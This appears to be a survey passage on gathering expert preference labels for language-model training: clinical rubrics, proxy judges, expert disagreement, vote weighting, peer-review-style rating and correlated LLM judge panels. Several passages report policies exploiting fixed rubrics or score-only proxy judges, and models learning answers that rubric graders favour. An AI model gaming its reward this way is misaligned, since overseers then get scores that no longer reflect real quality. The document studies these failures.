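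HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench, covers questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and a score adjusted for answer length. The adjustment is sensible because a longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric lists. *InclusionMed* also includes PhysicianBench, which has 100 cases in which a model works with electronic health records. Verifier programs check whether the records end up in the right state, and rubrics assess the reasoning and the written notes.

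A model that applies a rubric can still misjudge an answer. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that on MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks, a jury of language models agreed with clinicians at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while clinicians agreed with one another at 0.43. The jury could therefore stand in for a clinician about as well as another clinician could, but this is a low standard because the clinicians agreed so little.

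### Training on physicians' rubrics

Developers can also use a rubric score as a reward. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way, and in the same comparison it did substantially better on HealthBench than a model trained with a reward based on a simple rating scale.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experts' contribution in more detail. The team, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, took 103,575 public comparisons, mainly from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and HelpSteer3-Preference, and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 7,034 about medicine. Most of the original labels came from people without medical training. Three physicians then judged each pair again.

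This is close to the test for incompetent labels described at the start, in which experts review the same pairs. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time on average, while they matched the original labels 60% to 64% of the time. So lay and medical preferences differ, but by less than one might expect, since physicians disagreed with one another nearly as often as with the public.

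GPT-5.1 then received each pair and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that could explain that choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked the corrections. The physicians settled 75% of the rubrics in the first round and the rest in two more. In total, 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, which cost about $15,000. This comes to $2.16 and less than five and a half minutes per pair. If those hours include the three judgements as well as the correction and the check, each step took about a minute on average.

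Lyu and colleagues used the rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its score on HealthBench Hard, the most difficult part of the benchmark, rose from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above GPT-5.1-Instant's 20.8%. This gain alone does not show how much the physicians' corrections contributed, because GPT-5.1 had drafted the criteria. A strong model may be able to write much of a medical rubric unaided, since medicine has so many textbooks and published guidelines.

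HealthBench Hard itself uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics. A model trained on one set of rubrics may score well on another partly because it has learned to write the thorough answers that rubrics favour. A blind comparison of the old and new answers by physicians would provide stronger evidence.

Imitation alone worked less well. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics. The model's score on the 3,000 training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement.

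To avoid paying for a physician's review of every new question, the team also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle, for example, is that when only a physical examination could settle a serious question, the model should say so and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions, but nobody with medical training has checked whether each new rubric suits its question. A larger model trained with these rubrics reached 33.4% on HealthBench Hard.

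### A small expert budget and a cheaper judge

Rubrics like these stay fixed while the policy changes, and a policy can learn to exploit whatever they miss. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to solve this by returning to the expert during training. Their method uses a small language model as a proxy for the expert:

1. The policy trains against the proxy's scores.
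2. The expert checks a few of the policy's answers from time to time. When the expert's scores start to fall while the proxy's are still rising, training stops.
3. The expert writes detailed feedback on some of the latest answers.
4. The researchers use the feedback to update the proxy, and training continues.

They compared two ways of updating the proxy. Prompting puts the feedback into the proxy's instructions, usually as a rubric, and leaves the proxy itself unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the proxy on the expert's reviews until it writes similar ones. It also made the proxy robust enough for them to update it at fixed intervals, without waiting for over-optimisation.

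In each of the two settings, the expert was a language model, not a human. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI alignment research proposals and planned a first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The policy model also served as the proxy in both settings, and the expert was a much stronger model.

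Like Burns and colleagues, Ye and Benton measured success by the share of a performance gap that the method recovered. Ye and Benton set 0% at the policy's performance before training and 100% at its performance when the expert scored every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
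| Proxy with rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer reviews |
| Fine-tuned proxy, smaller budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer reviews | 100%, with 10 times fewer reviews |
| Fine-tuned proxy, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer reviews | 100% |

Prompting helped only Qwen, the weaker model. Haiku did no better with the expert's rubrics than with the basic grading instructions the expert used. Even for Qwen, most of the gain in the expert's scores came from the first update. Fine-tuning was far more effective in both settings.

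The expert's written feedback was more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained the proxy on scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 training steps after every update. When the proxy learned from the written feedback without the scores, it did as well as with both. A developer who pays an expert to read an answer should therefore probably ask for a paragraph of explanation as well as a score.

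The savings look less dramatic in hours. Prompting used about 3,000 reviews, 50 times fewer than direct training, which must have needed roughly 150,000. A twentyfold saving still leaves about 7,500 reviews. If a human editor spent 20 minutes reading and reviewing each story, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, about four times what Lyu and colleagues' physicians put in.

It is also uncertain how well the method would work with people. When Claude Opus graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, but human experts are likely to differ from one another by much more. In the second setting, the expert and the proxy were both Anthropic models, so the expert's taste may have been unusually easy for the proxy to copy. The study also measures only how well the policy learned to please Claude Opus, and a professional writer might not have thought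 the stories any better. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a model as the expert is a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice.

### Critiques written by models

Language models can also help experts judge answers through AI-assisted critique, in which a model lists possible faults and a person checks them before giving a verdict. Ye and Benton cite *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) as an example of using human supervision to improve such critiques. As with AI checks of mathematical papers, this saves the most time when a reported fault is easy to confirm. It helps much less if the rater can't tell a real fault from an invented one, because a confident false criticism could mislead the rater just as a polished wrong answer can.

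Reward models can write critiques for themselves too. When Wang and colleagues trained one to write a critique before giving a score, the best results rose from 82.4% to 84.2% on RM-Bench and from 73.7% to 75.1% on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 critiques for each answer raised them to 85.5% and 78.6%. Each critique takes more than 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward score, which makes the method demanding to use in training.

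### What a rubric leaves out

Rubrics work only to the extent that people can say what they value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of their taste people can put into words. They collected 317 million choices that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, and turned these into 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. The tasks include predicting which papers a conference accepted and which stories Reddit users voted for.

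They compared three models on each task. The first used only programs, such as a check that a code change passes its tests. In the second, a language model also applied rubric criteria, such as "misdirection" for jokes. The third, which they call the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, with the program and rubric scores as extra input. Like an ordinary reward model, it can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

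They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a text that people chose than to one that they didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that words can capture is

(AUC with programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, the rubric model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The rubric model's margin over 0.5 was about 57% of the full model's (0.165 / 0.292). The full model therefore learned something about these readers' taste that the criteria did not cover.

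The researchers may have missed some good criteria, so they estimated how many remained with a method ecologists use for animals they have not yet seen. If most newly proposed criteria repeat old ones, few probably remain to be found. They also tried to remove misleading clues, such as a post's time of day, that could have given the full model an unfair advantage.

These precautions support the claim that a gap exists, but its size is uncertain. The paper's main text reports that the estimate of missing criteria held up in all 30 tests on past data, while the appendix reports only 18. Adding criteria from other published methods improved the predictions by more than the estimate had allowed for on 10 of 13 tasks. With these criteria and the allowance included, the average share that words could not capture fell from 38% to 21%, and the share for the Reddit stories fell from 43% to about 27%.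 Better searches for criteria may reduce the gap further.

Spangher and colleagues report that written criteria capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Jokes were easier to describe than the researchers had expected, with criteria capturing about 85% of the votes on Reddit's joke forum.

Choices by editors and prize juries were the easiest to put into words, and public votes were the hardest. Lists of the best short fiction showed no gap. These results are encouraging for rubrics that aim to capture expert taste, although editors' and juries' choices were often hard for any of the models to predict.

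For mathematics, besides the 85%, Spangher and colleagues report that words miss 8% to 26% of the preference, depending on the task, and that programs miss at least 20%. The 85% is apparently a figure for the whole field, so one task can have a gap of 26% while the field's gap stays below 15%. The 20% also includes everything that a rubric could capture but a program could not. If words missed 8% of the preference in some task and programs missed 20%, rubrics would capture 12 points that programs could not.

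Even so, the numbers are not fully consistent. In the appendix's comparison of methods, the rubric model scored 0.576 and the full model 0.644 at predicting which answer a user of a mathematics website had accepted, which implies a gap of about 47%. The same calculation gives about 4% for a task about solutions to contest problems. Both gaps are outside the reported range, so the range is only a rough guide.

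These figures measure which answers and contributions people preferred, not how much of mathematics a proof checker can verify. Automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear predicted it better.

The gap affects which text a model picks. When the rubric model and the full model chose different answers to the same mathematics question, the full model picked the accepted answer 1.4 times as often as the rubric model did. The ratio was 1.5 for Reddit stories and 4.4 for predicting which papers other researchers would cite. Spangher and colleagues expect training against rubrics alone to push a policy away from the qualities that nobody has written down. They tested this only by ranking texts that models had already written, and leave a training run to future work.

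A rubric can stop a polished but wrong answer from scoring highest, while a reward model trained on experts' comparisons can learn preferences that the experts can't explain. But the model may also learn their prejudices, and nobody can check for these by reading its criteria.

### Experts who disagree, even with themselves

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) examines the gap between what individual experts say and what they do. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals based on patents, then described their backgrounds and explained how they assigned scores. The researchers tried to get a small Llama model to predict each expert's exact scores.

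Giving the model an expert's criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts than giving it only their background. Accuracy stayed the same for one expert and rose for one. The largest fall was 13 points, from 31.7% to 18.3%. The experts may have been relying on judgement that they couldn't put into words. They also wrote their explanations after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalisations. A stronger model might have made better use of the explanations.

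Accuracy also varied with the quality being judged, averaging 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time, so 4% suggests the model was using a different part of the scale from the experts. Such a mismatch is easier to fix than a failure to recognise innovation. Lin and colleagues think some qualities are harder because judging them takes knowledge from outside the proposal. But market size, which also seems to require such knowledge, was among the easier ones, at 34%.

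About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores this covers, and the percentages are possible with as few as eight, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, if an expert's standard moves by a point in three months, a model that reproduced the original scores perfectly would no longer match the expert's current judgment.

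Disagreement between experts also weakens the reward. Lyu and colleagues' physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs. Suppose that every physician has the same chance p of choosing the better answer in each pair, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

which gives p ≈ 0.82. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better answer then leads by about 1.5, roughly half the 2.94 for the experts in the earlier worked example, who were right 95% of the time. Physicians like these would have to supply about 39% of the labels, instead of 31%, to cancel out general raters who favour polish. Even a perfect reward model could predict an individual physician's choice only 82% of the time.

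More labels would average out random mistakes, but they would not help if the physicians had different standards. One might prefer an answer that covers every possible diagnosis, while another prefers one that a frightened patient can absorb. Averaging their votes would reward a compromise that neither asked for, and filtering out the pairs on which they disagree, as Nvidia did, would hide the conflict. Lin and colleagues suggest that models should represent several expert views and show where they differ, which a reward model cannot do if it gives each answer a single number.

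## Rating organised like peer review

When academic journals and conferences review a paper, several specialists each write a verdict with reasons, and an editor or committee weighs these reviews, which may conflict, to reach a decision. A developer could organise expert raters in a similar way, so that the preference data records decisions and the reasons for them instead of only votes.

### The steps

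Suppose that a language model has given two answers to a question about why a protein misfolds. Peer review of this pair could work like this:

1. A coordinator sends the pair to three raters who work on proteins.
2. Each rater picks the better answer and writes down why, without seeing the other verdicts.
3. The raters read one another's reasons and reply. One may point out that the more detailed answer confuses two diseases, and another may then change her vote.
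4. If they still disagree, a senior rater reads the exchange and decides. The senior rater can also throw out the pair because both answers are wrong.
5. The developer keeps a record of each rater's verdicts, checks some of them against known answers, and gives more weight to raters who do well.

Machine-learning conferences already do most of this for papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, one of the largest, handled 9,122 submissions in 2021. More than 8,000 reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The 708 area chairs recommended reviewers, ran the discussions and proposed decisions, and 95 senior area chairs helped with borderline cases and tried to keep standards consistent.

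In AI training, the early steps are the most familiar. Nvidia matched some raters to tasks by degree or work experience, and collected at least three verdicts, with short reasons, for each pair. The later steps have only partial precedents. In *ClinAlign*, a second physician checked the first one's corrections, but they were revising criteria, not debating a verdict. DeepSeek sent some proofs to experts when automatic grading was inconclusive. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave each comparison to the most competent teacher, but only in simulation. It is hard to say whether any laboratory combines all five steps, because companies disclose little about how they organise their raters.

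### How much each vote should count

If raters make independent errors and we know how often each one is right, we can work out the best weight for each vote. A vote from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p / (1 − p). An expert who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19, and a general rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the weight is

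w = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that this rule is the best possible under those conditions. The earlier worked example used the same formula to turn win shares into reward differences.

| Rater's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.85 |

If one expert prefers A and seven general raters prefer B, the totals are 2.94 for A and 2.84 for B. A narrowly wins, with about a 53% chance of being the better answer. If eight general raters prefer B, B has a 57% chance of being better.

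Weighting can matter even in a small group. If two raters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, a simple majority of the five is right 88% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the good raters alone. A weighted vote is right 93% of the time, because the weaker raters only decide when the two good ones disagree.

A rater who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so her vote for B counts as evidence for A. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that negative weights are mathematically optimal but can cause problems in practice. For instance, if a rater is usually wrong about hard proofs but usually right about easy ones, reversing all her votes would make her evidence on the easy proofs misleading.

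In practice, nobody knows the raters' exact accuracies. If a rater gets 19 of 20 test questions right, her true accuracy could plausibly be between 75% and almost 100%, which puts her weight between 1.1 and more than 6. A rater who gets all 20 right would have an infinite weight, so a developer would need to cap the weights.

A bigger problem is that the raters' votes may not be independent. If eight general raters all choose B because it is polished, their votes are closer to one vote counted eight times, and the formula gives them far too much influence.

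### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Test questions with known answers are hardest to find in the fields where developers most need experts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' accuracy without them. Their example was patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody knows the true answer. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom, confusion and similar states, sets it out in four steps:

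1. Use everyone's labels to guess the right answer for each item.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Guess the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can distinguish a rater who approves too often from one who rejects too often. It works well if most raters are competent and make different mistakes. But *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and that each rater's behaviour stays constant.

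That fails in the earlier example of polished wrong answers, where experts are right 95% of the time and general raters 30%. Suppose one expert and four general raters judge many such pairs. If the program starts from the majority vote, it guesses wrong on about 66% of pairs. Measured against those guesses, the expert seems to be right only 38% of the time and each general rater 75%. The expert's weight falls to about −0.5, so in the next round her correct votes count against the correct answer. After that round, her apparent accuracy falls to about 11%.

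A reliable rater can be misjudged even without such a strong shared bias. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a highly reliable rater who shares items with five others, three of them very unreliable. The good rater looks dubious when judged by agreement with those five.

The remedy, as with Hosseini and colleagues' method for learning whom to trust, is to test raters on questions that experts have already settled and score them separately for each subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest also looking at how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions. This could catch a careless rater, but it would miss one who always picks the polished answer.

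### Paying for honest reports

Scoring raters by how often they agree with others also gives them a reason to vote the way they expect others to. Economists have designed payments that reward honesty even when nobody can check the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains two of them, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, using academic peer review as its example.

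Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's report. The organiser needs to know some statistics in advance. Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that raters judging independently approve of 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A rater who approves of an answer should then expect another rater to approve with a probability of 68%, and one who disapproves should expect 32%. The organiser converts each report into the matching forecast, f, and pays

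1 − (outcome − f)²

where the outcome is 1 if the other rater approves and 0 if not. If the other rater is honest, a rater who approves of the answer earns 0.78 on average by saying so and 0.65 by lying.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the organiser to know those statistics. It asks each rater two questions, namely which answer she would give and what share of the others will give each answer. The score for her own answer is

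ln(share who gave that answer / share that the group predicted)

and she earns a further score for predicting the shares accurately. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) uses the example of an answer that 50% of people give. If they had predicted 25%, the answer is "surprisingly common" and scores ln 2, or about +0.69. If they had predicted 75%, it scores about −0.41.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who likes answer A will give a higher estimate of its popularity than someone who dislikes it. She will therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate A's popularity, which makes A the answer she thinks is most likely to score well. If everyone else answers honestly, her best strategy is to do the same.

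That reasoning depends on strong assumptions, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) states formally: all raters start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, the raters are interchangeable, and people with different opinions make different predictions. A panel of one expert and several general raters breaks the assumption that raters are interchangeable. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) objects to a related assumption, that raters who make the same observation end up with the same belief, and says its authors know of no situation where this is reasonable. Its alternative keeps the shared starting beliefs but only restricts how an observation may change them.

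Small panels are another problem. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), honesty is the best strategy in a large enough group, but the size needed depends on beliefs the organiser does not know. With three people, a typical number of referees, honesty is sometimes not the best strategy. The incentive to be honest also shrinks when people already know how others tend to answer. Any such payment should therefore depend on the first, independent verdicts and not on votes after a discussion.

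Researchers have started to apply these ideas to language models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum as a training reward, with groups of 64. In one training group, the answers had collapsed onto a single option but the predictions had not, so the group still scored well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a participant by how much its answer helps an expert predict what other participants will report. The resulting ranking can be used for evaluation or training.

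Neither method makes up for a rater's lack of expertise. A general rater who sincerely prefers a polished but wrong proof is reporting honestly, and both methods can pay her for that report. They are more useful for raters who could judge the answer but might not bother to read it.

### Experts in practice

Evidence from science supports the first step, matching raters to fields. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, when guessing would give 25%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half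 an hour per question on average.

With four options, and wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight for a vote becomes ln(3p / (1 − p)). That gives 1.72 for the experts and 0.44 for the others, so four non-experts who agree would slightly outweigh one expert. But non-experts do much worse on some of the questions. GPQA Diamond keeps 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

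GPQA tested whether people could find the right answer, which may be harder than recognising it when a model has explained it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to preference data. It describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read answers with citations from two models, and vote for the better one, adding a written reason if they wish. The first phase involved 102 researchers from four broad disciplines, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. They cast 20,832 votes and called both answers bad in 587 of them.

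To check the votes, the team had a second expert with a similar background judge 400 of the pairs. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. When experts judged their own pairs again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. If every vote were a choice between two answers and experts made independent errors, 82% agreement would correspond to each expert being right 90% of the time.

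The researchers also judged citations differently from the public. On *SciArena*, a citation that supported the claim helped an answer, and an irrelevant or contradictory one hurt it by about the same amount (coefficients of 0.155 and −0.154). On Search Arena, a similar site for general users, both kinds of citation helped almost equally (0.29 and 0.27). Longer answers also had less of an advantage on *SciArena*. The questions and formatting differed between the sites, so expertise may not explain all of this, but people who can't follow the literature would probably count citations without checking them.

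*SciArena* later opened to the wider research community. Three members of the team reviewed 150 of the new votes and could not judge 17 of them because they did not know the subject. They considered 9% of the remaining 133 votes wrong and another 17% debatable. An open site can therefore get decent votes from researchers, though even scientists sometimes lack the expertise to judge them. Model judges did worse, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' choice on only 65.1% of 2,000 pairs.

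*SciArena* covers the first two steps of the peer-review design, though its raters can choose whether to give reasons. The raters do not debate, and nobody settles their disagreements. It was built to rank models, not to train them.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they split the reviewers at random but divided the area chairs by hand so that each committee covered all the subjects. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

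Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 23.0% figure includes 118 papers, counted as agreements, that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. But many of the disputed papers were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements in which a chair had marked the decision as one that could go either way, the rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. After NeurIPS announced its decisions, chairs who had handled disputed papers saw the other committee's reviews. In 48% of their responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%,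 they stood by their own decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee was right.

Discussion did not bring the committees much closer. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. Within a committee, though, discussion seems to reduce disagreement. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, cites a study of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, in which reviewers of the same paper disagreed 9% to 10% less after authors had responded. A panel may settle on a shared view that a different panel would not have reached. At NeurIPS, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers.

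Huang used public reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers to estimate whether peer review became less reliable between 2017 and 2025, as submissions grew about 24-fold. Huang first estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between papers and how much from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. The method probably overstates how consistent reviewers are, since it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9% when tested against the 2021 experiment, where the real rate was 26.6%.

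This suggests that a single panel's verdict on a research paper is a noisy label. Corrected for chance, agreement between the NeurIPS committees was about 0.35 (kappa), much lower than between *SciArena*'s experts. But the tasks are quite different, because a conference has to decide whether a paper is important enough, while a rater only has to say which of two answers to the same question is better. Peer review for AI training would probably be more reliable for disputes about errors than for disputes about importance.

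### Objections to the scheme

Expert panels are expensive. If a developer wants 40,000 comparisons, about as many as in Nvidia's dataset, and three experts and a senior rater each spend 20 minutes on every pair, the work takes about 53,000 hours. At the $24 an hour that the *ClinAlign* physicians earned, it would cost nearly $1.3 million, and most specialists charge more. A developer could start with two experts and bring in the other two raters only when the first two disagree. If they agree on 82% of pairs, as on *SciArena*, the total falls to about 31,000 hours, but nobody would catch the mistakes that both experts make.

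Fully reviewing 2,000 pairs would take even less time, about 2,700 hours, and the results could be used to test ordinary raters and correct a model judge. This seems the most realistic use of the scheme. In fields that already have too few referees, such as research mathematics, it may be the only realistic one.

Delay is a related problem. NeurIPS 2021, which relied on unpaid reviewers, took four months from submission to decision. Preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and a model can change a lot in that time. An online panel could work faster because answers are much shorter than papers. Even after the model has changed, reviewed pairs can still serve as test questions for raters.

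Paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to collude. In the peer-prediction example, an honest rater earns 0.78 on average when she approves of an answer. If all the raters secretly agree to approve everything, each earns 0.90 every time without reading anything. Pairing raters at random, hiding their identities and mixing in questions with known answers would make collusion harder. One motive for cheating in academia, the hope that an author will return the favour, is weaker here because a model's answer has no human author.

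A panel could also favour safe, conventional answers. If raters gain influence by agreeing with others, the first person to recognise an unusual good idea will lose influence. The written reasons may not help much, because peer-review verdicts are among the hardest to capture in written criteria. Spangher and colleagues found that what the criteria miss tends to involve work that is novel, surprising or clearly written. The NeurIPS committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

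NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, which ruled out only four papers. A developer could likewise reward an unusual answer that one expert argues for, as long as nobody finds a serious error in it. This would also reward more mediocre answers, so it suits tasks where originality matters more than reliability.

Experts with the same training can share blind spots, which neither discussion nor a senior rater from the same background will expose. Choosing raters from different schools and professions helps. Written reasons also help when the fault is easy to check. In some of the disputed NeurIPS cases, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The two committees could probably have settled those cases quickly by sharing their reasons.

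### Panels of AI reviewers

Using language models as reviewers would remove most of the cost and delay. *APRES* (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with such reviewers and found that their decisions can be much more consistent than those of human committees. But models that make the same mistakes will agree with each other, so consistency does not show that the decisions are right.

To see how much a panel's votes are really worth, researchers use a formula from survey statistics:

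effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority choice of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across the three datasets, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

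The panel did no better than its best member, scoring 72.0% against 71.8% on one dataset and 77.7% against 84.2% on another. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a hypothetical independent one. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of them.

Panels can be useful even when their judges make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

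Stronger models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of models on pairs of answers from the RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. The frontier panel was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel added three Gemini models and five small open models.

| Panel and dataset | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
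|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, RewardBench | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models, RewardBench | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of eleven, RewardBench | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Five small open models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Three frontier models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the frontier panel was the most accurate even though its three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes, so independence does not make up for less competent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, voting made the frontier panel slightly less accurate than its average member. The mixed panel did best there, but with only 300 pairs, the small differences between panels may be due to chance.

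The correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench between models from three competing companies is the more worrying result, because it means a developer can't avoid shared blind spots just by buying judges from different suppliers. Hossain and colleagues tested whether preference training was the cause by training three small models with GRPO, but the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so the cause is still unknown.

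Their practical advice is to measure judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, then choose a voting method. When they tried this on eight sets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples for each, the program chose a plain majority vote every time. The trusted examples still helped show how far to believe the majority. In a specialist field, these examples would have to come from experts, so a panel of AI reviewers can extend expert judgement to more cases but can't replace it.
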